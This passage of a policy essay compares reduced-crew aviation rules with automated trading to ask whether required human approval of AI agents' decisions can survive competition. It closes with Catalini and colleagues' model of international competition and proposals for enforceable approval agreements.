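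EASA concluded in June 2025 (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025) that equal safety with smaller crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" in current cockpits. It had already postponed its decision on such crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025).

EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a pilot, and they could not meet it, but the study did not find that solo flying in cruise was more dangerous. A software company can usually stop reviewing code without proving anything to anyone first.

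EASA now plans to develop better cockpit technology for flights with two pilots and to use experience from those flights to judge whether smaller crews could ever be safe. The technology can then build a track record while both pilots are still on board. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is also moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation. The pilots' union ALPA, whose members have jobs at stake, warns in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews has not ended.

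In 1984, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, smaller jets whose certificates required two. It ended the exemptions in September 2026. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) describes incomplete training records and improper pilot checks, some with falsified records. In one category of training provider, 13 of the 14 exemption holders lost their exemption or could not extend it.

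The FAA also found that these jets had about twice the accident rate, when flown by one pilot, of similar Citations designed for a single pilot. The comparison doesn't show how much safer a second pilot would have made them. It also counts accidents per aircraft instead of per hour flown, and industry groups have questioned the data (Ryan, 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*).

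### Why approval survived in one industry and not the other

Removing people was worth far more in trading than it would be in airline cockpits, because a trader who waits ten seconds for approval may lose the trade, while an airliner doesn't arrive any sooner with one fewer pilot. In the market-share arithmetic, trading is closer to the 100-point case, and saving a pilot's salary on long flights is probably worth much less than 20 points.

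The two industries also differ in who suffers from mistakes. Knight bore most of its own loss, which gave it and its competitors a strong reason to install better controls. But a firm that bears the losses from its mistakes will choose whatever check works best for the money, which may not be a person. Airline passengers can die in a crash, and they can't easily judge beforehand whether a smaller crew is safe, so they depend on a regulator to require a second pilot.

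Neither industry could easily escape its rules by using a different market. The SEC applied the same standard to all American exchanges and similar trading systems, partly to stop business from moving to wherever the rules were weakest. An airline can't move its Paris-to-Rome flights out of Europe, and a foreign airline needs European permission to fly there.

An inspector can easily spot violations of a two-pilot rule by counting the pilots. The Citation exemptions were harder to police because the training companies that held them had no continuing involvement in the flights, and a pilot might not know that an exemption had ended. In trading, each order carries the identifier of a broker who is legally responsible for it. The SEC could therefore trace Knight's orders, but it brought its case over the missing controls only after the failure.

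A software company that uses AI agents is in much the same position as Knight. It gains a lot from speed, can measure many mistakes and pays for some of them itself. It may also compete with firms in countries that don't require code review, and outsiders can't see whether anyone read a change. Competition will probably end human approval of most individual changes at such companies, though a company may keep it for the few that could do serious damage.

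A health insurer's refusals are more like flights, because patients bear much of the harm and a competitor selling to the same patients usually has to follow the same local rules. But physicians can sign refusals without reading the files, so competition may reduce the time they spend on each one without removing the legally required signature. The limit on the insurer's output would then weaken even though the law had not changed.

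Catalini thinks calls to confine AI to assisting people are unlikely to survive competition, as Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*. He warns that failures can be severe when companies skip verification, and gives the example of the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes, then recovered. Automated trading continued after that crash and after Knight's loss, which supports Catalini's prediction.

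Airliners are the best counterexample, since regulators have kept automation in an assisting role in the cockpit for decades. But a rule for the whole economy would be much harder to enforce than a rule requiring two pilots in a cockpit. Inspectors would often have to decide, as the court did in the SCHUFA case, whether software was assisting a person or making the decision.

### When the competitors are countries

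Catalini and colleagues extend the argument to governments, which may fear falling behind a rival more than they fear unsafe AI. They write a country's security as

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ measures how much the rival's strength matters. Suppose a country has a capability of 10 if it keeps human approval and 14 if it doesn't. Dropping approval then adds 4 to its security, whatever its rival does.

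However, this formula leaves out the harm the country's agents might do at home, so it would favour dropping approval even if the country had no rival. If that harm amounts to 5, the country does better to keep approval whatever its rival does. If the harm amounts to only 3, each country gains 1 by dropping approval. But when ψ is 1 and both drop it, each ends up 3 worse off than if both had kept it, because their capabilities cancel out and the harm remains.

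Catalini and colleagues think governments will give the harm too little weight, because the threat from a rival is immediate and the danger from their own AI comes later. This is plausible for cyber operations, weapons and AI research, where one country's lead can threaten another. It is much less convincing for medical refusals or local building permits. A country that takes longer over those decisions may be poorer, but most of the mistakes it avoids would have harmed its own citizens.

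Some services fall between these cases because companies can sell them across borders. If foreign firms can analyse accounts or write software without human approval, domestic firms that must still get that approval may lose customers, even if neither government cares about military strength.

### What an agreement to keep approval would need

Catalini and colleagues call slowing automation "a futile goal", but they think some rules can work despite competition. They want democracies to form a coalition that admits foreign AI services only if the services meet verifiable safety standards. Foreign firms would then have less to gain by ignoring the standards, because they would lose access to the coalition's markets.

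The coalition would have to control enough of the market to make dropping human approval unprofitable. Suppose a firm earns $10 on every $100 of sales with human approval and $20 without it. If the coalition requires approval and accounts for half the firm's sales, dropping approval would lose the firm those sales and leave its total profit unchanged. If the firm could earn $40 per $100 without approval, the coalition would have to account for three-quarters of the firm's sales to have the same effect. As AI improves, an agreement may therefore need more members to remain as effective.

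A firm could also sell an approved service inside the coalition and an unapproved one elsewhere. The agreement would still protect customers in member countries, but approval would not slow adoption in the rest of the world. Restricting market access would have even less effect on AI that a government uses for its own research or armed forces.

Penalties must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. In the earlier example of two competing insurers, each earned $4 million a year more by dropping approval. If inspectors had a one-in-five chance of catching a violation each year, the fine would have to exceed $20 million, so a fine the size of Knight's would be too small. If the gain rose to $40 million, the regulator would need a fine of more than $200 million, much better inspections or the power to withdraw the insurer's licence.

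Inspectors also need evidence they can check. Catalini and colleagues propose cryptographic receipts, tamper-resistant records of which model did the work and what it did. Such a record could also show that a particular person approved the result, but not that she had thought about it. Regulators could enforce real attention more easily by limiting how many cases one reviewer may approve in a day, or by planting known errors among the cases to see whether reviewers find them. Either method would also make the rule more expensive to follow.

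An agreement may last longer if firms have a legitimate way to ask for an exception. FAA head Bryan Bedford says the agency considers an exemption only if an alternative gives "an equivalent level of safety", and he is open to extra training and aircraft modifications for the Citations. A rule on AI could similarly let an insurer drop human approval for one kind of claim once it had shown that its agents were as safe without it. Firms with good systems would then have less reason to evade the rule. But regulators who applied that test honestly would have to drop the approval requirement wherever AI passed, so the agreement would delay adoption but not permanently limit it.
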